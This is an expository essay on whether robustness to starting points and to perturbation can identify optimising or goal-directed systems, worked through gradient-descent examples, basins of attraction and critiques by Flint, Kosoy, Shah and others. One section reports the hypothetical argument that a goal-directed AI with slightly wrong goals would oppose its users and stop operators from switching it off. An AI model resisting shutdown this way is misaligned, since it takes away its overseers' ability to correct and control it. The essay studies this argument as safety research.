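# Robustness to starting points as a test for optimisation and goal-directedness

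## What the test is and why anyone wants one

AI safety researchers, and biologists well before them, have used robustness to starting points to identify systems that work towards an outcome. A system is robust in this sense if it improves on a wide range of starting conditions, or reaches the same small set of results from all of them.

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, describes one system that is robust to its starting point and one that isn't. The first is a short program that uses gradient descent to find the square root of two. It holds a current estimate x and computes the slope of the function (x² − 2)², which reaches its minimum of zero when x is √2. It then moves x a small step downhill, replacing x with x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2), and repeats until the slope is almost flat. The program reaches 1.41421 whether it starts at 1 or at 5. If someone changes the estimate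 to 5 halfway through, the next step takes it to 4.54 and the descent continues from there. The second system is a billiard table with the balls in motion. Where the balls come to rest depends on the shot, and moving one ball a few inches while the rest are still bouncing will probably lead to a very different final arrangement.

The code Flint prints is robust to its starting point only within a range, although he writes that the initial estimate can be any number whatsoever. Every start between 0 and about 15.8 reaches √2. A start of exactly 0 stays there, because the function has a small hump at 0 and the slope at the top of a hump is zero. A start of −1 ends at −√2. Any start further than about 22.4 from zero overshoots by more at every step and never settles.

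Under this test, a system is optimising to the extent that it takes nearly all of a wide range of starting points to better ones, by some fixed standard of "better". Under a closely related test, a system is optimising to the extent that it still reaches its target after being perturbed, which means being changed during a run by something outside the system. People often treat the two tests as one. For example, a reply in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a 2026 thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes things as more optimiser-like the more they converge on a target whatever the starting conditions and obstacles.

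Programmers who fit models to data use nearly the same words to describe a way of checking their results. *How to do multistart optimizations*, part of the documentation for the software library optimagic, recommends launching a search from several initial values to make sure that the result is robust to them. If enough of the searches converge on the same point, the procedure stops, and the user can be more confident in the answer, though still without a guarantee that it is the best one. These programmers already know that their program is an optimiser, whereas the question here is whether the same kind of agreement between runs could be evidence that an unfamiliar system is optimising at all.

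### The vocabulary, with a ball in a valley

Stating the test exactly requires a few terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems whose state changes over time according to a rule. A ball rolling in a valley can illustrate them.

A *state* is a full description of the system at one moment, enough to determine what happens next when combined with the rule for how the system changes. The ball's state has to include its velocity as well as its position, because a ball lying at the bottom and a ball passing through the bottom at speed have different futures. The *dynamics* are the rule, in this case gravity and friction acting on the slope. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that follows from a given starting point. If the rule is deterministic, exactly one trajectory follows from each state, as Alex Altair of the research group Dovetail explains in *Draft: Introduction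 to optimization*.

An *objective* is a function that scores states as better or worse. For the ball, the natural objective is height, and lower is better. An objective scores a state as it is, regardless of what it is likely to lead to. In Altair's example, a rocket is supposed to carry samples home from another planet. A sample waiting in the rocket scores no higher than one that has blown up after launch, because neither is on Earth. Improvement does not have to be steady. The ball rolls through the bottom and climbs some way up the far side, which worsens its score, before it settles. The relevant comparison is therefore between the start of a run and some point well after it.

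The *target set* is the small set of states towards which the system tends. Here it is the ball at rest at the bottom of the valley, or at the bottom of any one of its hollows if it has several. In dynamical systems theory, an *attractor* is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach. A satellite may stay in the same orbit around the Earth for years, but that orbit is not an attractor because, as Flint points out, a satellite that is nudged takes up a new orbit and shows no tendency to go back. The *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up in a given target set. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the same lowest point. The ball's basin is the valley up to its rim, so long as the ball is not moving fast enough to escape.

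Whether the billiard table passes the test also depends on the choice of target set. Flint holds that the table has no target set, which is right if one looks only at the balls' positions, because they don't tend towards any particular arrangement. But a state also includes velocities, and friction brings the balls to rest after every shot. States in which nothing moves are a tiny fraction of all the table's possible states, and the table reaches them from every starting point, even if someone interferes on the way. It therefore passes if the target set is "all balls at rest". A claim that a system passes or fails is incomplete until someone has named the objective or the target set. This is best done before the run because, as *Defining optimization*, a page of Dovetail's wiki, observes, one can always argue afterwards that whatever happened was what the system was optimising for.

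The claim also has to specify what may vary. In the square-root program, the starting point is the value of a single variable. The computer's state also includes the stored instructions, and the estimate will not recover if someone scrambles those. Flint gives the example of a self-driving car that can cope with being moved to a different spot on the road but not with a change to the memory that holds its code.

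### Process, part and goal

Whether a process optimises is a separate question from whether some part of it is an optimiser, and both are separate from whether anything in it has a goal. Much of the confusion in this area comes from answering one of these questions and assuming the others are settled.

Trajectories alone can show whether a process optimises. A ball rolling into a valley qualifies by that standard, which many people see as an objection to it. Even if the ball's motion counts as optimisation, the valley need not contain an optimiser. In *Order-theoretic optimization*, Altair warns that a system may be optimising without an optimiser in it, in which case there is "no one" to say which states are better.

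*Optimizer*, from the same wiki, suggests a way to tell when a part of a system should get credit for the optimisation. If two states of the whole system differ only within one region, and one leads to improvement while the other does not, that is good evidence that the optimisation belongs to that region. Suppose, to adapt an example of Flint's, that a barrier crosses the slope and a robot has the job of getting the ball to the bottom. While the robot works, the ball gets over the barrier, but if someone cuts the robot's wires, the ball stays behind it. The test correctly credits the robot.

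The procedure seems to count as an optimiser anything the process cannot do without. Daniel Filan, whose example Flint takes up, asked about the liver of a person who is working to make money. Two states that differ only in whether the liver functions lead to very different bank balances, but it would be absurd to call the liver an optimiser of bank balances. Altair concedes that the evidence may not be sufficient, though he has a different difficulty in mind, about parts that produce the effect singly but not in combination. Flint responds to the liver example by giving up the word "optimiser" and asking only whether the system as a whole is optimising. This avoids the absurdity but doesn't identify which component of a larger system to worry about.

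The word "optimiser" is also ambiguous in another way. *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) distinguishes a system that solves a formal optimisation problem, such as a computer running gradient descent, from a system that pushes its surroundings in a certain direction, as a human does. The square-root program is an optimiser only in the first sense, because it changes nothing outside its own memory.

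Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses noughts and crosses to show that a system can perform well without pursuing a goal. One player works out the consequences of each possible move and picks the best, while another looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. They play identically from every starting position, so varying the starting position cannot distinguish them. But if the rules are reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the calculating player is still unbeatable and the one with the table loses to almost anybody. Shah's intuition is that only the calculating player was trying to win. He proposes that a system is goal-directed if one can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal.

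In that example, the rules of the game changed but the state of the board did not, so a test that varies only starting points would have missed the difference. The *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (2021) found no one who denied that reasonably competent goal-directed systems adapt to changed circumstances, but it found no agreement on how goal-directedness relates to optimisation. Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems. The review doubts this, because a system might have a goal but be too incompetent to reach it.

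### Why AI safety researchers want a criterion

People want a test because some arguments about what powerful AI systems would do depend on those systems having goals. In what Shah calls the misspecified goal argument, a very intelligent system will make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, it will become an adversary of the people it was supposed to serve. The prediction that an AI system would stop its operators from switching it off also depends on the system having goals, which it could not achieve while off. Shah accepts the misspecified goal argument if the system has goals, but he doubts that intelligence alone guarantees that it does. He suspects that people sometimes assume a goal merely because they have no better model of something that impresses them.

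So a good deal depends on being able to tell which systems pursue outcomes, and there is no agreed way to do it. *Defining optimization* states that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system in the sense that matters for this research, and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". This is one person's view, since Altair wrote the wiki alone and asks readers, in *About this wiki*, to take its statements about agents and optimisation as opinion. But the reply in the 2026 LessWrong thread also calls the definition of an optimiser an open research question.

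Dovetail wants both a definition and an effective method of applying it, and finding one would not guarantee the other. A definition in terms of basins could be exact but useless for a system with more possible starting points than anyone could try. A test based on behaviour is attractive because an investigator can begin it without understanding the machinery. How much it would reveal about the machinery depends on what Dovetail calls the *Agent structure problem*, the conjecture that a system which behaves like an agent is probably built like one. If the conjecture is mostly true, observation from outside puts a bound on how agentic a system is. If it is false, some systems could perform reliably across a wide range of environments without the structure of an agent. Dovetail infers that these would be less dangerous, but that seems too quick, because a system that brought about a harmful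 result from almost any starting point would be a hazard whatever its internal structure.

The test is also too broad to single out the agents that safety researchers were looking for, because a ball rolling into a valley passes it. Dovetail's *Optimization* describes agents as a special type of optimisation process, and an especially dangerous one because, unlike the ball, they are "trying" to make the changes they make.

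### Where the idea came from

The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell gave an early statement of the idea in his 1945 book *The Directiveness of Organic Activities*, one chapter of which is available in abridged form as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). One of his marks of goal-directed activity was that an organism may reach the same end from different beginnings. Philosophers of biology took up the subject in the mid-twentieth century, and the discussion settled on two properties: plasticity, which is reaching a goal from varied starting points, and persistence, which is returning to a path towards the goal after a deflection. Flint reached similar ideas through computer science. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier measured optimisation by how improbable the final result was, and Flint contrasted his own account with this one, replacing improbability with robustness.

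Russell stated five rules, which he thought held normally but not always. Action stops when the organism reaches the goal. Otherwise, it usually continues. The action may vary, with one method replacing another or making up for its shortcomings. The organism may reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings, so the end-state is more constant than the route. Finally, conditions limit the activity but do not determine it. His evidence that organisms can reach the same goal from different beginnings came largely from regeneration. When an experimenter removes the lens of a newt's eye, a new one grows from the upper edge of the iris, a tissue that plays no part in forming the lens in the embryo. When a biologist separates a sponge's cells by squeezing it through fine silk, the cells gather into clumps and rebuild the main features of a sponge's body within five or six days.

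Russell did not think this rule was enough by itself. He noted that a stone rolls downhill until it reaches the bottom, and that an inorganic system may reach the same stable equilibrium from different starting points. He considered living things distinctive because they persist actively, switch to other means when one fails and get results despite difficulties. He saw an element of striving behind all this, mostly unconscious. An experimenter has no obvious way to measure striving, but can put an obstacle in an animal's path and see whether it finds another way round.

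## Why an optimiser should improve many starting points

A single good result is weak evidence about the process that produced it. For example, the rule "add 1 to the current number" has nothing to do with square roots, but from a start of 0.41421 it reaches 1.41421 in one step. Flint's program needs about 900 steps from the same start, so judged on that run alone, the rule is better at finding the square root of two.

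The blind rule did well because the start happened to suit it. When we call a system an optimiser, we instead explain its success by a tendency towards better states, which would probably have led it to one from other starts too. If that explanation is right, the system should improve many starting points, including ones that nobody picked to suit it.

That argument assumes a system is an optimiser and concludes that it should improve many starts. Using the result as a test means reasoning in the other direction, which requires the further premise that systems which are not optimisers rarely improve many starts. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) makes the inference in Bayesian terms: if an outcome would be very improbable without any optimisation, it is strong evidence of optimisation. A reader's comment below the essay points out a gap in this. If we know that any optimiser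 would achieve a result that chance achieves only once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, then a result that chance achieves once in 1,024 tries is evidence against an optimiser, because an optimiser would have done far better. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how probable the result is under the optimising explanation compared with its rivals.

It also matters who picks the starting points, because an investigator can choose a range that favours the blind rule of adding 1. Suppose the aim is to make (x² − 2)² smaller, and the investigator tries only starts between −30 and −2. Adding 1 improves every one of them, while a step of Flint's program improves about 73%.

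A system can also have a tendency that holds only over a narrow range of starting points. Flint says that every basin has a finite extent, so failure from distant starts doesn't show that the tendency is absent. The test therefore measures how robust the tendency is over a stated range.

### Two versions of the test

To state the test exactly, one needs a probability distribution over starting points, a run length T and an objective f. Low values of f will count as better here, as they did for the ball's height. Write x(0) for a start and x(T) for the state at the end of the run. One version of the test asks how often the system ends better than it began:

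improvement rate = the probability that f(x(T)) < f(x(0)), when one draws x(0) from the chosen distribution.

The other version replaces the objective with a target set A and asks how often the system ends up there:

arrival rate = the probability that x(T) is in A, when one draws x(0) from the same distribution.

Dovetail uses the first idea when it defines an optimising system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. Flint's definition, which uses target configurations, is closer to the second. Physicists and applied mathematicians already use a quantity much like the arrival rate, called basin stability. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) defines it as the probability that a start chosen from some region lies in the basin of a given attractor. A start in the basin reaches the attractor eventually, but *Bounding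 the first exit from the basin* (2017) uses a finite-time version. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) notes that an investigator can estimate basin stability without knowing the shape of the basin, by drawing starts and seeing where they end up.

Neither version implies the other. A system that always settles into the worst possible state arrives reliably but improves nothing. A person who keeps getting richer improves without reaching a final state, and Flint concedes that a bank balance has no upper bound and so no fixed point. In a review of *The ground of optimization*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects to target sets for a related reason. She thinks that, for agents, it is more natural to score states on a continuous scale than to divide them into good and bad.

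The versions agree in one common case, when the target set contains every state that scores below some threshold. Any run that starts outside such a set and ends inside it has improved its score.

### The square-root program, start by start

For Flint's program, f(x) = (x² − 2)². Collecting the terms of its downhill step gives the whole rule in one line:

new x = x · (1.008 − 0.004x²)

The program's robustness depends entirely on the factor in brackets. At x = √2 the factor is exactly 1, so the estimate does not change. The estimate grows between 0 and √2, where the factor is slightly more than 1, and shrinks above √2, where the factor is less than 1. The factor reaches zero when x² = 252, at x ≈ 15.87, and is negative beyond that, so the estimate changes sign. When x² = 502, at x ≈ 22.405, the factor is −1 and the estimate alternates forever between x and −x. From any starting point further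 out, the estimate moves further from zero at every step.

| Positive start | Where the run ends |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (it never moves) |
| 0 to 15.87 | √2 |
| 15.87 to 21.00 | −√2, after one jump across zero |
| 21.00 to 22.12 | √2, after two jumps |
| 22.12 to 22.35 | −√2, after three jumps |
| 22.35 to 22.405 | √2 or −√2, in ever narrower alternating bands |
| above 22.405 | nowhere: the estimate grows without limit |

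Negative starts mirror positive ones, so those just below zero go to −√2. Starts exactly on a boundary between bands are exceptions, because they eventually land on 0 and stay there. A start of 20 goes to −11.84, then −5.30, and settles at −√2. A start of 23 goes to −25.5, 40.5 and −225, and on the eighth pass through the loop the numbers become too large for Python and the program stops with an error.

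Flint's "any number whatsoever" is therefore wrong for most of the program's starting configurations, which he describes as those that set the estimate to each number the computer can represent. The code stops once the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸, so it stops immediately if the start is within about 1.25 billionths of zero. In the standard 64-bit format, nearly half of all representable numbers are that close to zero, and about half are further out than 22.4, where the program also fails. Fewer than 2 in 100 reach √2 or −√2. Sampling evenly from an interval gives a much higher success rate, which is one reason to state the distribution.

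The start at exactly 0 is less worrying. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that, for a broad class of functions, gradient descent with a random start and a small enough step almost surely converges to a local minimum or goes towards minus infinity. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) groups peaks with saddle points and shows that the starts which converge to either have measure zero, so a random draw has zero probability of picking one. However, these results describe the limit of infinitely many steps, and a finite run can still be slow. A start of 0.001 leaves the hump at zero, but it grows by only 0.8% per step at first and takes more than 800 steps to get near 1.

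The "small enough step" condition matters here because no fixed step size works for every start. With step size s, the program diverges once x² exceeds 2 + 1/(2s). Reducing s from 0.001 to 0.0001 only moves the boundary from 22.4 to about 70.7.

Larger steps cause a different kind of failure that separates the two versions of the test. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses gradient descent on a function of this shape. For Flint's program, its results mean that √2 stops attracting nearby estimates once the step size passes 0.125. The estimate then ends up alternating between two values, and with still larger steps it becomes chaotic, until the bounded behaviour ends at 0.25. With a step size of 0.13, for example, a typical run that stays bounded ends up alternating between about 1.26 and 1.53, or between the same two values with minus signs. A start of 2 improves, since f falls from 4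 to less than 0.2, but a start of 1.4 gets worse because it was already almost at the minimum. The program improves most of the starts from which it doesn't diverge, but almost none of them arrives at √2.

It can also be hard to predict where starts near the edge of the basin will end up. In the table, a small change to a start of 22.4 can switch the result from √2 to −√2. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) finds a stronger effect in a problem with many minima. When the step size is near its critical value, starts from an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the boundary can end at minima of almost any sharpness (how steeply the function curves there) that the step size allows. An investigator may be able to say that such starts improve without being able to predict which minimum they will reach.

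### How many is "many"?

Suppose an investigator draws starts evenly from the interval between −30 and 30. Flint's program improves those within 22.405 of zero, which is about 75% of them. By symmetry, half of those improved starts end at √2 and half at −√2. So about 37% of all starts reach the target if it is √2 alone, and about 75% do if −√2 counts as well.

The 75% figure should be compared with the results of rules that don't favour better states. One step of the blind rule "add 1" improves about 49% of the same starts, because it moves nearly all the negative ones closer to zero and nearly all the positive ones further away. A rule that discards the start and draws a new number from the same interval improves 50% on average, since either of two random draws is equally likely to be the better one. A system can therefore improve half of its starts without any tendency towards better states,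 so "many" has to mean more than half.

The comparison also depends on the run length. Flint's program reaches 75% on the first step and stays there. The blind rule falls to about 42% after ten steps and to zero after sixty, because by then it has moved every starting point well past the minimum.

The 37% arrival rate is stronger evidence of optimisation than the 75% improvement rate because it is much further above chance. A random draw from the interval lands within 0.001 of √2 about once in 30,000 tries, so the arrival rate is more than ten thousand times its chance level. The improvement rate is only one and a half times its chance level.

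Counting improvements also ignores their size. Yudkowsky's essay measures size in bits. It takes the probability that a random state would be at least as good as the one the system reached, and counts how many times 1 must be halved to get down to that probability. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* subtracts the bits of the starting state from those of the final state, which leaves only what the system added. For example, a random draw from the interval does at least as well as a start of −20 two times in three, so that start is worth 0.58 bits. Adding 1 raises this to 0.66. Flint's program stops within about six ten-billionths of √2 or −√2, which a random draw would match about once in 24 billion tries, so it ends with about 34 bits. Both rules improve the start, but Flint's program gains more than 400 times as many bits.

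Bits, however, depend only on the order of the states and ignore how far apart their scores are. A start of 23 diverges to infinity under Flint's program, but it can lose no more than 0.38 bits, because the worst it can do is rank below every state in the interval. The average of f gives the opposite impression. After one step, three-quarters of the starts have improved, but the quarter that got worse has raised the average from about 161,000 to about 2.2 million. Which measure matters depends on how bad a failure would be.

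*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, seeks a measure that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another. The measure should not change when the scores are rescaled, and it should not depend too heavily on the worst possible outcome. One attempt measures every outcome against the worst, but then adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the measured optimisation arbitrarily small. The post finds no satisfactory measure, and a sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, presents evidence against the project of deriving one the way measures are derived in information theory. A tester may do better to report the improvement rate and the sizes of the gains and losses separately.

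All these figures need a baseline, and people disagree about where it should come from. In the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter objects that if optimisation means reaching surprising states, then an optimisation algorithm you wrote yourself wouldn't count as one, because you know where it will end up. The reply is that the states should be surprising on the assumption that no optimiser is present. Another commenter thinks this assumption hides the entire problem, because to say how much harder it is to get a taco in a desert than in Berkeley, you already need to know how likely tacos are to turn up in each place. When the test varies starting points, the distribution of starts can serve as the baseline, as in the random redraw. The investigator still has to choose that distribution, but the choice is explicit.

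Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* seems to use many starts for the opposite purpose, to decide how much of a run's gain to discount. He averages the gain over a set of starts, treats that average as the system's default behaviour, and credits a particular run with only the difference. Flint's program improves its estimate by default, so a typical run would score about zero. The conflict goes away if the starting state includes the computer's whole memory. Most arrangements of the memory contain no square-root program and leave the estimate unchanged, so a start that contains one gains far more than average.

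### Several places to stop

Flint's function has two equally good minima. Other functions have minima of different depths, and a system that only moves downhill can stop in a shallow one. For example, adding x to Flint's function gives (x² − 2)² + x. Its lowest point is near x = −1.47, where its value is about −1.44, and it has a second minimum near x = 1.35, where its value is about 1.38. When starting points are drawn evenly from between −2 and 2, the same gradient method improves practically all of them, but about 47% end up in the worse minimum.

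When a system has several local minima, Flint puts all of them into the target set. A ball in a valley with several hollows therefore still counts as an optimising system, which seems reasonable, since the ball runs downhill from everywhere. But it also passes whether it ends up in a good hollow or a bad one. Testing whether the system finds the best outcome requires a target set that contains only that outcome.

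A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* argues that climbing the only hill in a landscape seems to take less power than finding the highest of many peaks, even if a random draw is equally likely to hit either summit. Yudkowsky answers that this concerns the effort a search takes, which his measure deliberately leaves out. Varying the starting point captures some of this difference. A simple climber reaches the top of a single hill from anywhere, but it reaches the highest of many peaks only if it starts nearby. A better searcher reaches that peak from most of the landscape.

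Even a search from many starting points can miss the best minimum if that minimum has a small basin or lies outside the bounds from which the starting points are sampled. The multistart procedure in optimagic, for example, needs these bounds to be finite.

### Fitting the objective to the result

In the earlier example, Flint wanted the square root of two and wrote an objective function with its minimum there. With an unfamiliar system, the investigator has to supply the objective, and could choose one that makes whatever happened look like success. For example, if the final state scores 0 and every other state scores 1, where lower is better, any run that ends in a different state from its starting one has improved. In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair shows that if the final state is ranked best, a single run counts as strong optimisation, and as infinitely strong if the states are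 continuous.

Altair answers with an analogy to coins. A fair coin is as likely to land heads twenty times in a row as to produce any other sequence of twenty flips, about one in a million. Twenty heads still make people suspect the coin, because there is a simple alternative that predicts them with certainty, a coin that always lands heads. A coin bound to produce a particular jumble of heads and tails would also predict that jumble perfectly, but its tiny prior probability cancels this advantage. Similarly, an objective that singles out an arbitrary state has a tiny prior probability. Altair proposes basing the prior on the length of the shortest program that describes the pattern, with shorter descriptions more probable.

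Varying the starts strengthens this answer. Suppose someone claims that a billiard table was optimising for the arrangement in which the balls came to rest. After a second shot the balls lie differently, and the claimant has to add the new arrangement to the objective. Each further shot adds another, so the objective grows as fast as the results it should explain and never predicts the next one. Yudkowsky's essay describes the same trade-off in terms of message length. Some of the evidence is used to infer what the supposed optimiser wants, and the hypothesis is useful only if it then predicts enough of the rest. In practice, an investigator can infer the objective from some of the starts and test it on the others. The billiard claim would fail this test, while "(x² − 2)² gets smaller" would hold up well for new starts within the basin.

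Another precaution is to limit the objectives in advance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines a measure that applies either to a known utility function, which specifies how much better one outcome is than another, or to a stated class of such functions. The class has to be narrow enough for some systems to fail. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates the problem with leaving the objective open. If a ball comes to rest in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, someone could take those frequencies as the ball's utilities. Scoring the ball against them would be circular, because they were derived from its own behaviour.

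These precautions don't remove every fitted objective, because some of them are short. If larger numbers score better, the blind rule "add 1" improves every start, including those held back for testing. Altair's argument from simplicity can't exclude this objective. A reader of his draft asked whether he had really described optimisation or only non-randomness, and the blind rule is certainly non-random. Yudkowsky also requires that a description in terms of optimisation be more useful than the best description without it. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. Likewise, "it maximises the number" predicts nothing about the blind rule that "it adds 1" doesn't already predict.

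Altair also suggests checking whether the system still maximises the same function in other environments. On a counter that returns to 0 after 99, a rule that always adds 1 would go from 99 back to 0, while a system maximising the number would stop at 99.

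## Recovery from perturbation, and when it is the same property

In every run so far, nothing interfered with the system after it started, but Flint's definition of an optimising system also covers runs in which something does. According to *The ground of optimization*, an optimising system tends to evolve towards one of a set of target configurations (Flint's word for states) from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. If something perturbs the system on the way, it still heads for the same target set.

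The "system" includes whatever does the work. Flint gives the example of a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, beds, lighting, a power source, materials, a blueprint and incentives to follow it. The chamber as a whole tends towards a state that contains a finished house. Its basin includes every arrangement of the materials in which the builders are still fit to work, and the target set is the tiny fraction of arrangements that match the blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. But if someone scrambles the contents of the chamber so thoroughly that no builders or usable materials remain, no house will be built.

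The target set can contain many states, and a perturbation may change which of them the system reaches. A young tree that loses some branches will end up a different shape, but it will still grow to full size. The system also doesn't have to recover from every perturbation. Flint grades robustness by how many kinds of change a system can recover from and how large those changes can be. A ball in a valley recovers from changes to its position and velocity, but it won't roll to the bottom if someone reshapes it into a cube.

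Flint's two main negative examples respond to interference differently. On the billiard table, a small difference grows into a large one, whereas a push to the satellite makes a difference that neither explodes nor goes away. Only the builders remove the difference. Flint compares this with a standard condition on mathematical models, that the outcome should change continuously with the starting state. The satellite meets that condition without being an optimising system, because robustness also requires the system to end up in the same target set as before. (Flint later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system stably settles into. This conflicts with his own observation that the satellite doesn't return to its old orbit.)

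### Kosoy's objection

In her review of *The ground of optimization*, Kosoy argues that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because the tendency must continue as long as a perturbation doesn't push the system out of the basin.

A perturbed run is equivalent to a run from a new starting point if the system follows the same rule at every step and its state includes everything the rule uses. Suppose a system has been running for 100 steps when somebody changes its state to c. After n more steps, its state is the result of applying the rule to c n times, which is also the state of a system that started at c and ran for n steps. The perturbed system therefore reaches the target set if and only if c is in the basin.

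The same argument covers any finite number of perturbations, because only the state left by the last one matters. Conversely, an experimenter who can set the state to anything during a run can find out what would happen from many different starts by resetting the state many times in one long run.

Flint's own examples support Kosoy. If the builders had started with the wall missing, they would have built it, so the basin already accounts for their recovery. Billiard balls that start in a different arrangement come to rest in a different arrangement, and a satellite launched into a different orbit stays in that one. Removing the clause about perturbations would leave all three verdicts unchanged. Flint nearly concedes the point when he discusses a capped bottle of water. He says it is not an optimising system because its target set is no smaller than its basin and because a water molecule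 moved outside does not come back. He then remarks that the second reason is the first one restated.

The equivalence concerns only where the system ends up, not how far it strays on the way. A turntable that turns only clockwise and stops when a mark on its rim reaches a sensor will stop there from every starting angle. But if someone nudges it one degree past the sensor, it has to travel another 359 degrees to get back. It recovers in Flint's sense, but many textbook definitions of an attractor would exclude its resting place because they also require states close to the attractor to stay close to it.

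### When the rule changes with time

The proof assumed that the rule stays the same. Many optimisation programs violate this assumption by taking smaller steps as they go.

Consider a program that minimises x²/2 by gradient descent. The slope at x is simply x, so a step of size s multiplies the estimate by 1 − s. Let the step sizes be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. From a start of 1, the estimate goes to 0.5, then 0.375, then 0.328, and ends near

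(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16) … ≈ 0.289.

The program never reaches the minimum at 0, but it removes about 92% of the objective from any start other than 0.

If someone resets the estimate to 1 after five steps, the large steps are already over and the next one is only 1/64. The remaining factors multiply to about 0.969, so the estimate ends near 0.97. If the target set is everything within 0.3 of zero, a run that starts at 1 reaches it, but a run reset to 1 after five steps doesn't. Kosoy's argument fails here because whether a run reaches the target from 1 depends on how many steps it has already taken.

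Counting the clock as part of the state restores the equivalence. Let the state be the pair (x, k), where k is the number of the next step. The rule becomes

(x, k) → (x · (1 − 1/2ᵏ), k + 1),

and this rule never changes. The original run starts at (1, 1), while the reset puts the system at (1, 6). These are different states, and only the first lies in the basin. A run that started at (1, 6) would end near 0.97 too, just like the perturbed one. If the person resetting the estimate had also reset the clock, the system would have been back at (1, 1) and would have ended near 0.29.

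The basin now has a different width for each reading of the clock:

| Steps already taken | Furthest estimate from 0 that still ends within 0.3 of it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.30 |

After ten steps, the program can hardly correct anything. An investigator who varied only the starting estimate would miss this, because every ordinary run starts with the clock at its first reading.

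Adding a clock also means the system never returns to exactly the same state, so the target set has to include a range of estimates at every clock reading. Flint wondered whether dynamical systems theory studies attractors that operate along only some of a system's dimensions. Kosoy replied that such an attractor is just a submanifold (a smooth, lower-dimensional surface within the state space) and that this is completely standard.

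A changing rule doesn't always prevent recovery. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the estimate after n steps is 1/(n + 1) of the start, which shrinks towards zero. A reset to 1 after five steps only delays this. A fresh run from 1 takes 99 steps to reach 0.01, while the reset run takes 594 steps after the reset. The second program can always correct itself because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, whereas 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to only 1.

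### Hidden memory

A system may also carry information that the experimenter doesn't reset. Programs that use gradient descent often add *momentum*, which makes each move a fixed fraction of the previous move plus the usual downhill step. Suppose Flint's square-root program keeps 90% of its previous move and starts at 3 with no stored movement. Left alone, it overshoots √2, comes back and settles there. After five steps, its estimate is about 2.10 and falling by about 0.24 per step.

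If the experimenter then sets the estimate to 0.5 without changing the stored movement, the estimate keeps falling, crosses zero three steps later and settles at −√2. A fresh start at 0.5 would have climbed to √2. To reproduce the fresh start, the experimenter would also have to clear the stored movement.

The food in Flint's chamber has a similar effect. A half-finished house will probably be finished if the builders have months of food left, but not if they have a day's worth, even though the bricks are arranged the same way in both cases.

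Hidden memory can also help a system recover. A text editor that keeps a backup can restore a document that someone deletes during a session, but the same editor leaves the page blank if it starts with an empty document and no backup. If the state is defined as the document alone, the editor recovers when it is perturbed into the empty state but not when it starts there. If the state also includes the backup, these results are consistent, because the two cases involve different states.

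### Repeated noise and deadlines

Kosoy's argument covers what happens after the last perturbation, but sometimes perturbations never stop. For example, a system might halve its distance from the target at every step if that distance is less than 1, and otherwise move away and never return. Starting at the target, it recovers from a single kick of 0.6. But if a kick of 0.6 in the same direction follows every step, the distance after each kick is 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, so the third kick pushes the system out of the basin. Testing only single kicks would therefore overestimate its robustness.

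This result is compatible with what Kosoy wrote, since she excludes perturbations that push the system out. Smaller kicks are a harder case. If each kick is 0.4, the distance climbs towards 0.8 and the system stays in the basin forever, but once the kicks begin, it never gets within 0.1 of the target again. The system still tends towards the target, in that every step halves the distance. But it would fail a test that counts arrivals, even though every undisturbed run from within the basin succeeds. Adding a clock or a memory to the state doesn't help here. We have to include the noise in the system and ask where the noisy system tends to go.

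A deadline can also make a late perturbation worse than a bad start. Without the limit of 1, and with ten steps to get within 0.01 of the target, the halving system succeeds from any start up to 10.24 away. But if a perturbation leaves it 5 away after the fifth step, it fails, because the remaining five steps reduce the distance only to about 0.16. Making the number of remaining steps part of the state solves the problem, as including the clock did.

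Deadlines are hard to avoid because the improvement rate and the arrival rate both use a fixed run length, and physical systems have time limits anyway. Flint notes that if his sealed chambers stay closed long enough, their power runs out and everything inside decays into a uniform gas. His remedies include saying that a system optimises up to some time T and assuming an external power source. *Defining optimization* similarly suggests that optimisation may be a temporary property of a trajectory.

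### Damage to the mechanism

The perturbations so far have changed what the system moves, such as an estimate or a wall. A perturbation can also change the mechanism that moves it. For example, if someone scrambles the square-root program's instructions, the program follows a different rule, so what the old rule would do from a fresh start is irrelevant to whether the program recovers.

Some systems are much more vulnerable than others to changes in the system itself. Flint considers a robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot. It may cope well if someone moves the vase, but many tiny changes to its circuits would stop it working. A change to its code could also give it a new target that it pursues just as reliably, which Flint calls retargetability. A tree has no separate mechanism that someone could damage while leaving the rest intact, and it can grow a new trunk if someone cuts it down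 at the base. A test that varied only where the vase starts would not detect this difference between the robot and the tree.

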